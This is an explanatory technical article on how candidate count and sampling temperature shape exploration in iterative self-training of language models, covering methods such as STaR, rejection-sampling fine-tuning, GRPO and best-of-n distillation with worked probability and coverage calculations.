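# How candidate count and sampling temperature steer exploration in iterative self-training

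## What is iterative self-training, and where do candidate count and temperature enter it?

Iterative self-training improves a language model by training it on text it has generated. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and because it usually draws each token partly at random, it can answer the same question in many ways. The model generates candidate answers to each question in a training set, an automatic check selects the good ones, and the developers adjust the model to make similar answers more probable. They then repeat the process with the adjusted model. The approach suits mathematics and programming in particular, because a machine can check a final answer almost instantly, whereas a person needs some time to write a worked solution.

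Each pass through sampling, selection and training is one round. The check used for selection is called a verifier, and it may be an answer key, a test suite for a program, or a reward model, which is a second model that scores answers. Developers set two numbers before sampling. The candidate count, N, is the number of complete outputs the model generates per prompt in one round. The sampling temperature, T, controls how strongly the model favours its most probable next token. Together, N and T shape the set of sampled outputs, which are the only outputs the verifier can check and training can strengthen.

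### One round on one problem

Take the question "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and gives 2 pencils away. How many are left?" The answer key holds 10. With N = 6, a model might write:

1. 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10
2. 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10
3. 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10 (the same sum in other words)
4. 3 × 2 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10
5. 3 + 4 = 7, 7 − 2 = 5
6. 3 × 4 = 12

The first four solutions match the answer key, including 3 × 2 + 4, which reaches 10 through faulty reasoning. In the simplest version of the loop, the developers discard the two wrong answers and fine-tune the model on the rest, shifting its parameters to make those token sequences more probable. Half of the training examples use 3 × 4, so the model will probably take that route more often in the next round. The faulty solution also becomes a little more likely. Another sound route is to take the two pencils out of one box and count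 what remains, which gives 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. The model did not write that solution in this round, so none of the training examples support it.

### How the main methods fill in the loop

Most of the methods in use today date from 2022 to 2024, but the scores reported in those years are outdated because the models were weak by present standards.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. It generated one chain of reasoning, or rationale, per question, always choosing the most probable token. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the rationales that ended in the right answer, then repeated the process. When a rationale ended in a wrong answer, they discarded it and had the model try the question again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new rationale reached that answer, it joined the training set without the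 hint. They found that without this second attempt, the loop eventually stops solving new problems, because a failed problem supplies no training signal. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model reached 72.5% with the hints and 68.8% without them. Fine-tuning GPT-J to answer directly yielded 60.0%.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses many attempts instead of hints. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), Yuan, Yuan and colleagues drew 100 candidates per question, discarded those with a wrong answer or false arithmetic, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Three of the pencil answers would survive: one copy of the multiplication, the repeated addition, and the nonsense, whose equations are each true on their own. The seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced an average of 53.3 correct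 candidates per question, of which 5.25 were distinct. Training on these raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 35.9% to 41.7%. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) reports that RFT is still widely used, including as a warm-up before reinforcement learning.

Yuan and colleagues ran the loop once, whereas expert iteration repeats it. The name comes from game-playing research, where a fast "apprentice" program imitates a slower "expert" and then helps to form the next expert. With language models, repeated sampling plus a filter serves as the expert. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) drew 96 candidates per question, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and retrained from the base model in every round. When they began with a model already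 trained on human-written solutions, accuracy stopped rising after two rounds.

Unlike RFT, which filters candidates, best-of-n distillation ranks them. A reward model scores all N candidates, and only the highest-scoring one becomes a training example, even if others were nearly as good. The aim is for the model to produce in one attempt what previously took N attempts and a reward model. The boundaries between these methods are loose. For example, Havrilla and colleagues count reward-ranked fine-tuning, a 2023 method that also trains on high-scoring outputs, as a form of expert iteration.

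All of these methods train the model to imitate its best outputs and make no use of the failed ones. Iterative preference training uses both. Its usual algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2024) applied it to a model that wrote Python programs for merging several language models into one. In each of three rounds, the model wrote 3,000 programs, of which typically 100 to 300 ran. The researchers scored those by the quality of the merged model and paired the top 3% with the bottom 10%, discarding the middle. V-STaR, which the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes, keeps the incorrect solutions that STaR discards and uses them to improve a verifier, which is refined alongside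 the generator.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) belongs to reinforcement learning, where one update step plays the part of a round. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model generates a group of N candidates for a question, and each candidate i with reward rᵢ receives an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

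A positive advantage makes the candidate's tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less so. If the pencil answers earn 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47. Each of the four passing answers then gets +0.71, and each of the two failing ones −1.41. Every candidate counts, unless the whole group scores alike. If all six are wrong, or all six right, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model next to nothing, as Zhou spells out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.)

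*DeepSeekMath* compared several of these methods on a small model. RFT that drew fresh samples from the current model performed about as well as one-off RFT at first and clearly better later, which is evidence that repeating the loop matters. GRPO did better still, but it both penalized wrong answers and took its rewards from a trained reward model, while RFT used a plain correctness rule, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

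### Temperature, entropy and pass@k

Before each token the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the temperature divides them first:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how spread out the result is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0:

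| T | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 | 0.97 |

As T approaches zero the first token takes everything, which is greedy decoding, the method in STaR.

Suppose the third token begins an unusual but sound solution. Among 16 candidates, it will appear on average about 0.25 times at T = 0.5, 1.4 times at T = 1 and 2.4 times at T = 1.5. Matching the T = 1 average at T = 0.5 would take about 91 candidates. The two settings can only partly substitute for each other, though, because temperature affects every token of the answer, not just the one where the solutions diverge. Raising it to favor the unusual opening also makes later mistakes more likely. Higher entropy doesn't guarantee different ideas either. Gurung and colleagues point out that a higher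 temperature can change the wording without changing the underlying approach.

The standard measure of what a model can reach with repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way of estimating it. Generate n attempts, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

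pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 sets of five, and 56 of them miss both correct attempts, so pass@5 = 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. The tempting shortcut is to take the success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. That estimator is biased, and on average it comes out too low.

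### The settings in published work

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions whose value is not yet known. Most of the self-training methods above have no separate step for it. The model explores by sampling, and N and T control how widely, even if they were chosen for other reasons. An output that is never sampled can't earn a reward, but it can still become more likely, because training on one output changes the probabilities of others. For example, the arithmetic model of Zelikman and colleagues solved many nine- and ten-digit additions without having trained on any that long. Such gains still come from training on outputs the model did sample.

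Researchers have given quite different reasons for their settings. The table includes the later reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

| Source | N | Training T | Stated reason for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | 1 | greedy | less variance; hotter sampling gave worse models |
| Yuan and colleagues | 100 | 0.7 | copied from an earlier paper |
| Ishibashi and colleagues | 3,000 | 1.2, falling to 0.85 | explore first, exploit later |
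| *DeepSeek-R1* | 16 | 1.0, then 0.7 in the second reinforcement learning stage | higher values gave incoherent text in that stage |
| Gurung and colleagues | 4 to 64 on programming problems | 1.5 in the hotter runs | a sweep: more problems solved, no severe loss of quality |

Only Ishibashi and colleagues set out to manage exploration across rounds. They lowered the temperature on a fixed schedule, Tₜ = T₁ / (1 + 0.2(t − 1)) in round t, and noted that people using iterative DPO had traditionally set it by hand. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged a drawback of their approach, which they described as "potentially biased exploration". They had tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, but these produced more answers that were correct despite faulty reasoning, like the 3 × 2 + 4 of the pencil problem, and training on those answers hurt performance.

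Other work treats the choice as a routine setting. *DeepSeekMath* lists 64 outputs per question alongside a penalty coefficient and a maximum length, but gives no temperature there. The run card in Zhou gives a group size of 8 and an evaluation temperature, but no training temperature. When GRPO users do explain a large N, the reason may have little to do with discovery. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt than older methods because it scores each answer only against the other answers to the same prompt.

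Available compute can also limit the choice of temperature. When Yuan and colleagues tried RFT on a model with 33 billion parameters, the model produced 88.7 correct candidates per question at T = 0.7, but only 2.78 were distinct, and training on them brought no improvement. At T = 1.0, the number of correct candidates fell to 82.4 and the number of distinct ones rose to 4.77. The researchers thought that some temperature would probably have worked, but sampling from such a large model was too slow for them to search for it.

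### Training temperature and evaluation temperature

After training, researchers sample from the model again to measure how good it is. This evaluation sampling has its own temperature and count, neither of which affects what the model learned. It is easy to confuse with the sampling that produces training data because papers use the same words for both, and sometimes the same numbers. For example, Havrilla and colleagues generated N = 96 candidates per question at T = 1.0 to make training data, then reported pass@k with k = 96 from samples at T = 0.7.

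The best temperature for evaluation also depends on the metric. For one of Chen and colleagues' code models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a single attempt should be the model's safest, while a hundred attempts should differ from one another. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that models that write out long reasoning are commonly run at 0.6. It also found that scores for the same model could vary by more than 3 points between runs with 16 or fewer responses per question, so it used 64 even to estimate pass@1.

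The choice of evaluation sampler can affect scores more than a change in training does. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), versions of a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model scored 12 to 18 points differently under greedy decoding than at T = 0.6, because greedy decoding made the model repeat itself endlessly. For a Qwen2.5-Math model, the two averages were within 1.7 points. Training temperatures are therefore hard to compare unless every model is evaluated with the same sampler, and even a shared sampler may suit one model better than another.

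## How do candidate count and temperature set the chance of finding a rare solution?

Take one prompt in one round, and suppose that a solution worth finding appears in a single attempt with probability p. The N candidates are independent attempts, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. At least one finds it with probability

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The formula is exact here because p is the true rate, not an estimate from a few samples. N is the exponent, and temperature affects the result by changing p.

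For a group of eight candidates, Zhou tabulates these chances:

| p | No success among 8 | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| 0.10 | 43.0% | 57.0% |

If each of N candidates has probability p of being the solution, the chance of finding it is close to Np while Np is small, so doubling N nearly doubles the chance. Even odds require N = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 0.69/p. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) contrasts a solution that appears once in five attempts with one that appears once in 100,000. Four candidates give better than even odds of finding the common solution, while even odds of finding the rare one require about 69,000.

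The ninth candidate matters only if the first eight fail and it succeeds, which has probability p(1 − p)⁸. This probability is largest at p = 1/9, where the extra candidate adds 4.3 percentage points. At p = 0.002 it adds only 0.2 points, because it will probably fail, and at p = 0.5 it also adds 0.2 points, because at least one of the first eight has almost certainly succeeded.

Eight failures are weak evidence about p, because a model that solves a problem in 31% of attempts will still fail eight times in a row about one time in twenty. Qu notes that no finite sample can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, and therefore asks about "effective" support, meaning whether successful answers are common enough to turn up with a given sampler and budget. A model that is unlikely to find a solution at N = 8 and T = 0.7 can still be likely to find it at other settings.

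### What training gets from a group that misses

In GRPO, a question changes the model only through the advantages of its candidates. Leaving aside length normalisation, the clipping that limits each update and any penalty for drifting from the starting model, the update for one question x is

(1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability of candidate yᵢ, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that candidate more probable. When all the rewards are equal, each one matches the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the whole sum vanishes. The standard deviation is then zero too, so programs usually add a small constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero. Equal rewards simply contain no information about which attempt was better.

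Zhou stresses that when every sampled answer to a question is wrong, training doesn't reward any of them. That question contributes no update, but updates from other questions still change the shared parameters.

A group is successful if at least one candidate shows the solution and earns the reward. If exactly one of N candidates succeeds, the mean reward is 1/N and the standard deviation is √(N − 1)/N, so that success gets an advantage of √(N − 1). For N = 8 that is +2.65, against −0.38 for each failure. In a group where half the candidates succeed, each success gets only +1. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare solution once it appears, but at p = 0.01 a group of eight has exactly one success 7.5% of the time and more than one only 0.3% of the time. Over a whole run, these small chances can still add up to many successful groups.

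Empty groups are common with real models and datasets. In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Llama3.2-3B-Instruct until each question had a correct one. More than 28% of the training questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, took at least eight attempts. Some of those questions took that many by chance, since a problem with p = 0.2 needs eight or more attempts 21% of the time. In one example from GSM8K, the model solved a question about babysitting wages on its second attempt and one about sit-ups on its tenth. Eight candidates for each would be more than the wages question needed and too few to solve the sit-ups question. Splitting the same sixteen candidates into four and twelve would give a training signal on both. The paper's method chooses such splits as results come in.

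When all N candidates fail, rejection sampling gets no training examples from the question, which drops out of that round. STaR's hints were meant to fill this gap. The hardest questions are the most likely to drop out, so the training set favours questions the model can already answer. With eight candidates, a question with p = 0.5 supplies four correct examples on average and a question with p = 0.01 supplies 0.08, a ratio of fifty to one before duplicates are removed. When all eight candidates succeed, rejection sampling trains on all of them, while GRPO gets no learning signal from the question.

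Best-of-n selection with a reward model never leaves a group empty, because it always keeps the highest-scoring candidate. If every answer is wrong, the model trains on the wrong answer that the reward model scored highest.

### One rare choice and two hundred routine ones

A worked example shows how the gain from heat at a rare choice weighs against the later mistakes it causes. Suppose that a solution begins with an unlikely choice, to which the model gives probability 0.01, against 0.99 for a single alternative that leads nowhere. Then come 200 routine tokens, each correct with probability 0.999, with one alternative that ruins the answer. When there are only two options, the softmax formula turns a probability q at T = 1 into

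q(T) = q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T))

The success rate of one attempt is this value for the opening times the 200th power of the value for a routine token.

| T | Rare opening chosen | All 200 tokens correct | Success per attempt | N for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 99.0% | 0.14% | 498 |
| 1.0 | 1.00% | 81.9% | 0.82% | 85 |
| 1.2 | 2.13% | 53.2% | 1.13% | 61 |
| 1.5 | 4.46% | 13.7% | 0.61% | 114 |

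Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 makes the opening 2.1 times as likely and multiplies the chance of getting through the routine tokens without a slip by 0.65, so each candidate is more likely to succeed. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.5 makes the opening another 2.1 times as likely but cuts the chance of avoiding a slip to about a quarter of what it was, so each candidate is less likely to succeed. The best temperature is about 1.21. Lowering it to 0.7 nearly eliminates slips but makes the opening so rare that a 50% chance of finding the solution requires almost six times as many candidates as at 1.0.

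The best temperature depends heavily on length. It is about 1.58 with 50 routine tokens instead of 200, and about 0.94 with 1,000, so a long solution can need cooler sampling even though its opening is just as rare. The best temperature also depends on the problem. If the favoured opening were the sound one, a single attempt would succeed 81% of the time at T = 1, 52% at T = 1.2 and 13% at T = 1.5. A training run that uses one temperature for every prompt therefore has to balance finding rare solutions to some problems against solving others reliably.

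Dividing a solution into one real choice and many routine tokens is a simplification, but it resembles what models do. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle* that most tokens are nearly determined by the text before them and only a few are "pivotal". Models sometimes correct their own mistakes, in which case the example overstates the harm of a high temperature. But it also understates the harm by allowing only one wrong token at each routine step, when a real vocabulary has thousands and a higher temperature makes all of them more likely. If the 0.001 error probability were spread evenly over 100 tokens instead of assigned to one, all 200 routine tokens would be correct in about one in 8,800 attempts at T = 1.5, compared with one in seven in the table.

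### Options that no number of samples will find

Truncation addresses that long tail of poor tokens by removing unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, often 0.95. The sampler then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to 1.

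In the example, a threshold of 0.95 would make every routine token correct, because the right token passes the threshold alone. It would also remove the rare opening, because the alternative has probability 0.99 and passes the threshold alone too. The success rate per sample would then be exactly zero, so the chance of finding the rare solution, 1 − (1 − 0)^N, would be zero for every candidate count N. If the software applies the temperature before truncating, raising the temperature restores the rare opening only above about T = 1.56. At T = 1.5, the favoured opening still has probability 0.955. Top-k would keep the rare opening for any k of 2 or more, but with a real vocabulary it removes every token ranked below k, even those nearly as probable as the tokens it keeps.

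Truncation and a low temperature reinforce each other. Zhou evaluated models at T = 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.95. If temperature is applied before truncation, these settings discard either of two candidate tokens when the model originally gave it less than about 15% probability. Even 256 attempts can't produce a solution that requires a discarded token, although the model itself gives that solution some probability. The number of problems a model is found to solve therefore depends on the sampler as well as the model.

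### Why more samples bring fewer new approaches

If the goal is to find several different solutions, the formula applies to each approach separately. Suppose a model uses four sound approaches to a problem with probabilities 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01. The expected number of distinct approaches among N candidates is the sum of the chances of finding each one at least once. This gives an average of 1.7 approaches with eight candidates and 3.2 with 64. Sampling eight times as many candidates less than doubles the number of approaches found because, on average, 90% of candidates use the most common one.

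Independent samples from a language model tend to be similar because they come from a distribution concentrated on a few approaches. Gurung and colleagues observe that the samples are often surface variants of a single strategy. The results of Yuan and colleagues fit this pattern, with 100 candidates per question, 53 correct and about five distinct among them.

To see whether variety can substitute for volume, Gurung and colleagues took programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved in at most two of 64 attempts. Some training sets came from 4 or 64 independent samples per problem. For others, the model first proposed four different approaches, either as a plain list or as paths through a tree of decisions, and then wrote a solution following each one. All of these sets kept only correct programs. On similarly hard problems from two benchmarks outside the training data, average pass@8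 was as follows:

| Training data | Pass@8 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.9% |
| 4 independent samples | 1.1% |
| 64 independent samples | 1.8% |
| 4 samples from a tree of approaches | 6.7% |
| 4 samples from a list of approaches | 7.6% |

The sample counts leave out the one extra model call per problem that planned the approaches for the varied sets, but that call takes little compute compared with 60 more samples. Planned variety also produced more correct programs at the same budget, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the variety of approaches. When the researchers trained only on the *incorrect* programs from the varied sets, pass@8 was still 5.0% for the tree and 5.4% for the list.

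### Coverage as a limit on exploration

All of these calculations start from p, which depends on the model at the start of the round. Learning theorists study this dependence as coverage, which here means how much probability the model already gives to good answers.

Chen and colleagues compare the model π̂ with a reference policy π that answers well, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to answers. They define the coverage profile as

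Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

for a random prompt x and an answer y drawn from the good policy. It is the share of good answers that the model makes at least N times rarer than the good policy does, so a low value is better. If the good policy always writes one particular solution to each problem, Cov₆₄ is simply the share of problems on which the model writes that solution at most once in 64 attempts.

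A low Cov_M is provably sufficient for best-of-n to work. If Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M ln(1/ε), then the average reward of best-of-n is at most Cov_M + ε below that of the good policy. With M = 100 and ε = 0.05, 600 candidates are enough.

The argument that coverage is also necessary uses the discovery formula. Suppose the verifier rewards only answers that the model is at least 2N times less likely to write than the good policy is. If the good policy writes such an answer with probability s, the model does so with probability at most s/(2N). Since 1 − (1 − p)^N is never more than Np, N candidates succeed with probability at most s/2, so best-of-n earns at most half the good policy's reward. This proof assumes a worst-case reward, so poor coverage doesn't make best-of-n fail on every task. When only the final answer counts, for example, any line of reasoning that reaches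 it is acceptable, and Chen and colleagues point out that a weaker kind of coverage is then enough.

Coverage can also get worse while a model appears to improve. In an experiment with small transformers that had to find paths through graphs, 90% of the training graphs followed one rule and 10% followed the opposite rule, and the models couldn't learn to tell the two kinds apart. Overall fit to the data improved steadily during training, but coverage peaked midway and then declined as the model fit the common kind of path better and the rarer kind worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted success within N attempts better than overall fit did. A developer who starts self-training from the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore start with a lower p on uncommon solutions.

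Best-of-n only draws samples from a fixed model, and a cleverer algorithm might do better. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines how much better. It measures coverage by the largest ratio π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and answers, where π_ref is the starting model and π* is the best policy under a penalty for moving away from it. This coefficient is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the starting model to get a high reward by chance. In the temperature example, a policy that always writes the solution has a coefficient of 1/0.0082, or about 122, at T = 1, and about 88 at T = 1.2.

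Their lower bound applies to a simplified class of models, in which training adjusts only a final layer of weights on fixed features. Only one hidden answer earns the reward. An algorithm can draw from the starting model until that answer appears, which takes on the order of the coefficient in samples. It can also search for parameter settings that make the answer likely, which takes a number of samples exponential in the number of features. Unless the algorithm checks a sizeable fraction of all possible answers, it needs roughly the smaller of these two numbers of samples. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any model in the class, so adjusting the weights between draws doesn't remove this requirement.

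Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that reduces the amount of verification needed. It draws many answers but sends a prompt-answer pair to the verifier only if it differs enough from those already checked. The number of checks then doesn't depend on coverage, though the number of draws still does. This helps most when checking takes a lot of work, as with human judges. In mathematics, checking against an answer key takes almost no effort, so most of the work is in drawing answers.

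Exploring step by step can also reduce the number of draws. If a solution needs three rare choices, each with probability 0.01, a complete attempt makes all three about once in a million tries. An algorithm that can restart from a partial answer can work on one choice at a time, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of making it on each try. Foster and colleagues prove a similar gain under the added assumption that the best policy has the same token-by-token form as the model. The coefficient can be 2^H or more for a whole answer of H tokens while being at most 2 for a single token. Ordinary best-of-n and GRPO lack this advantage because they sample complete answers from the beginning.

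Another theorem in the same work no longer has a valid proof, though its conclusion may still be true. It states that algorithms which explore only by changing the training objective can't be efficient in both verification and computing time. The proof assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with a deterministic algorithm, which rules out the randomized version too. The lower bound on the number of draws doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so it still holds.

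These results don't settle how much coverage reinforcement learning needs over many updates, and Chen and colleagues list the minimal conditions as an open question. A single-round calculation ignores that learning on one problem can raise p on another. Qu tested part of this on three small language models, using synthetic tasks that required combining several skills. Some models could perform every skill reliably on its own but failed to improve under reinforcement learning because their training samples never included a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined tasks, enough for complete solutions to appear occasionally, reinforcement learning produced substantial gains.

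## What happens when best-of-n selection is repeated over many rounds?

In one round, best-of-n selection makes a rare good answer at most n times as likely. Over several rounds these gains multiply, and so do random losses, reward model errors and the effect of temperature. The easiest case to analyse is an ideal loop, in which training reproduces the distribution of selected answers exactly.

### Selection without sampling error

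Rank every possible answer to a prompt by reward, with no ties, and let F(y) be the probability that a single sample is no better than answer y. The best of N samples is no better than y only if all N are no better, which has probability F(y)^N. A model that matches this distribution starts the next round with F(y)^N in place of F(y), so a second round gives F(y)^(N²), and M rounds give

F_M(y) = F(y)^(N^M)

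M rounds of best-of-N amount to one round of best-of-N^M from the original model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) used this identity to design BOND, Google DeepMind's method for best-of-N distillation.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, where C is the best and A the worst. With N = 4, the shares change as follows:

| Round | Equivalent N | A | B | C |
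|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 65.6% | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 16 | 18.5% | 66.6% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 64 | 0.1% | 52.4% | 47.4% |
| 4 | 256 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 92.4% |

C's share almost quadruples in each of the first two rounds, then grows more slowly as fewer other answers are left to replace. B's share rises to two thirds before C overtakes it, so a developer who stopped after two rounds would have a model that mostly gives the second-best answer.

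Sessa and colleagues compared fixed and regularly updated best-of-N targets on a summarisation task. With a fixed target of best-of-4, 8 or 16, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller N. When the target was best-of-2 or best-of-4 from a model they updated every 1,000 training steps, the reward kept rising, faster with 4 than with 2. Both kinds of target gave about the same reward for a given distance from the starting model. Their practical version of the method uses best-of-2 throughout.

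In the ideal loop, N affects only how fast the loop converges. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that it converges for any N of at least 2, provided that the starting model gives every answer some probability. In the limit, only the answers with the highest reward remain. Best-of-2 takes eight rounds to get as far as best-of-4 does in four.

### Distance from the starting model

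The usual measure of how far selection has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of ln(π_new(y) / π_start(y)). For continuous rewards, where ties and repeated answers have probability zero, best-of-N gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Replacing N with N^M gives the value after M rounds:

KL = M ln N − 1 + 1/N^M

With N = 4, the divergence is 0.64 after one round, 1.84 after two, 3.17 after three and 4.55 after four. Each additional round soon adds close to ln 4, or 1.39, so the divergence grows roughly linearly while the equivalent single-round N grows exponentially.

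*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the one-round formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound for language models, because a language model has a finite set of outputs and can produce the same one twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derived the same bound under weaker assumptions. The formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. For four rounds of best-of-4 (N = 256), every output's probability must be far below 1 in 65,536. Long free-form answers can meet this condition, but short ones usually don't.

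In the A, B, C example, the true divergence is 4.17 after four rounds and can never exceed ln 100, or 4.61, its value when the model always answers C. The formula exceeds that limit in the fifth round. A pass/fail verifier also limits the divergence. If a fraction s of the starting model's answers pass and selection chooses at random among those, the limit is ln(1/s), because selection changes nothing once every answer passes.

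Sessa and colleagues also showed that best-of-N exactly solves a familiar reinforcement learning problem, that of maximising a reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. The reward is essentially the logarithm of an answer's rank, and the penalty has strength 1/(N − 1). After M rounds, the strength is 1/(N^M − 1). With best-of-4, it falls from 1/3 after one round to 1/255 after four, even if the developers keep every setting the same.

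### When the sample is finite

In the ideal loop, training copies the whole best-of-4 distribution, including answers that no one has sampled. Ten rounds would then raise an answer's probability from one in a million to more than half, with only 40 candidates per prompt. A single round would need about 693,000 candidates to have even odds of producing that answer. In practice, 40 samples would almost certainly not contain it.

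Suppose the developers draw 100 answers to the A, B, C question in the first round, as 25 groups of four, and keep the best of each group. The probability that all 100 draws miss C is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If that happens and the developers fit the model exactly to the 25 kept answers, C will have probability zero, and later rounds will never sample it.

If C appears in the first round, it is unlikely to be lost later. It wins its group, so it makes up at least 1 in 25 of the kept answers, and the next 100 draws miss it with probability at most 0.96^100, or 1.7%. Over all rounds, the chance of losing C is 37.3%, only slightly more than the 36.6% from the first round alone. The chance of keeping C depends much more on the number of draws in that first round than on how the developers divide them into groups. With a single group of 100, C would appear just as often, but only one answer would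 be kept for training, and a model fitted exactly to it would give that answer from then on.

Without selection, C would be much more likely to disappear. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, showed that repeatedly refitting a simple word-frequency model to its own samples is identical to the Wright–Fisher process, a standard model of random drift in population genetics. A word's expected share stays the same from round to round, but its actual share fluctuates, and a word that drops to zero never returns. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that in a two-outcome model the probability of eventually losing an outcome is one minus its starting share, which would be 99% for C. The loss can take many rounds, roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original data.

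This drift still applies to answers that the verifier scores equally. If two correct approaches have shares of 60% and 40%, two randomly chosen answers use different approaches 48% of the time. With n kept answers per round, that figure is multiplied by 1 − 1/n on average each round. After five rounds, it falls to about 39% with 25 kept answers and 46% with 100. Drift alone is slow when both approaches are common, and it mainly threatens approaches that are already rare.

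Unlike a frequency table, a neural network gives every token some probability and can generalise from one prompt to another. The probability of an answer missing from the training data therefore seldom drops to exactly zero, though the answer may become too rare to sample again. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that trained networks behave like Wright–Fisher drift plus a measurable bias. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), a small pretrained language model lost rare words faster than drift predicts the first time it trained on its own text, and more slowly in later rounds. Neither comparison involved a verifier, so they support only the drift part of the calculation.

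### What the loop converges to

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a gentler form of selection. Their example was an image generator that shows users several pictures and trains its successor on the ones they pick. In each round, the model produces N candidates, and a curator picks candidate xᵢ with probability

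exp(r(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ))

where r is the reward. The best candidate is the most likely choice, but it doesn't always win.

The theorem assumes that the next model matches the distribution of picked samples exactly, which requires unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. It also assumes that rewards have a maximum, r*, and that the starting model gives answers with that reward a positive probability. Each round then raises the average of exp(r) by at least

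((N − 1)/N) × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*)

The average can't rise above exp(r*), so the gains must shrink to zero, and the variance of the reward must shrink with them. The model converges to its original distribution restricted to the answers with reward r*, rescaled to sum to 1.

With a pass/fail verifier, r* is the reward for a pass, so all passing answers remain in their original proportions. In the pencil problem, repeated addition would remain half as common as multiplication, and the faulty 3 × 2 + 4 would also remain. In the ideal loop, selection by correctness therefore doesn't favour the most common correct approach. If rare correct approaches disappear, something else must be the cause, such as finite samples, the temperature or a reward that scores one correct answer higher than another.

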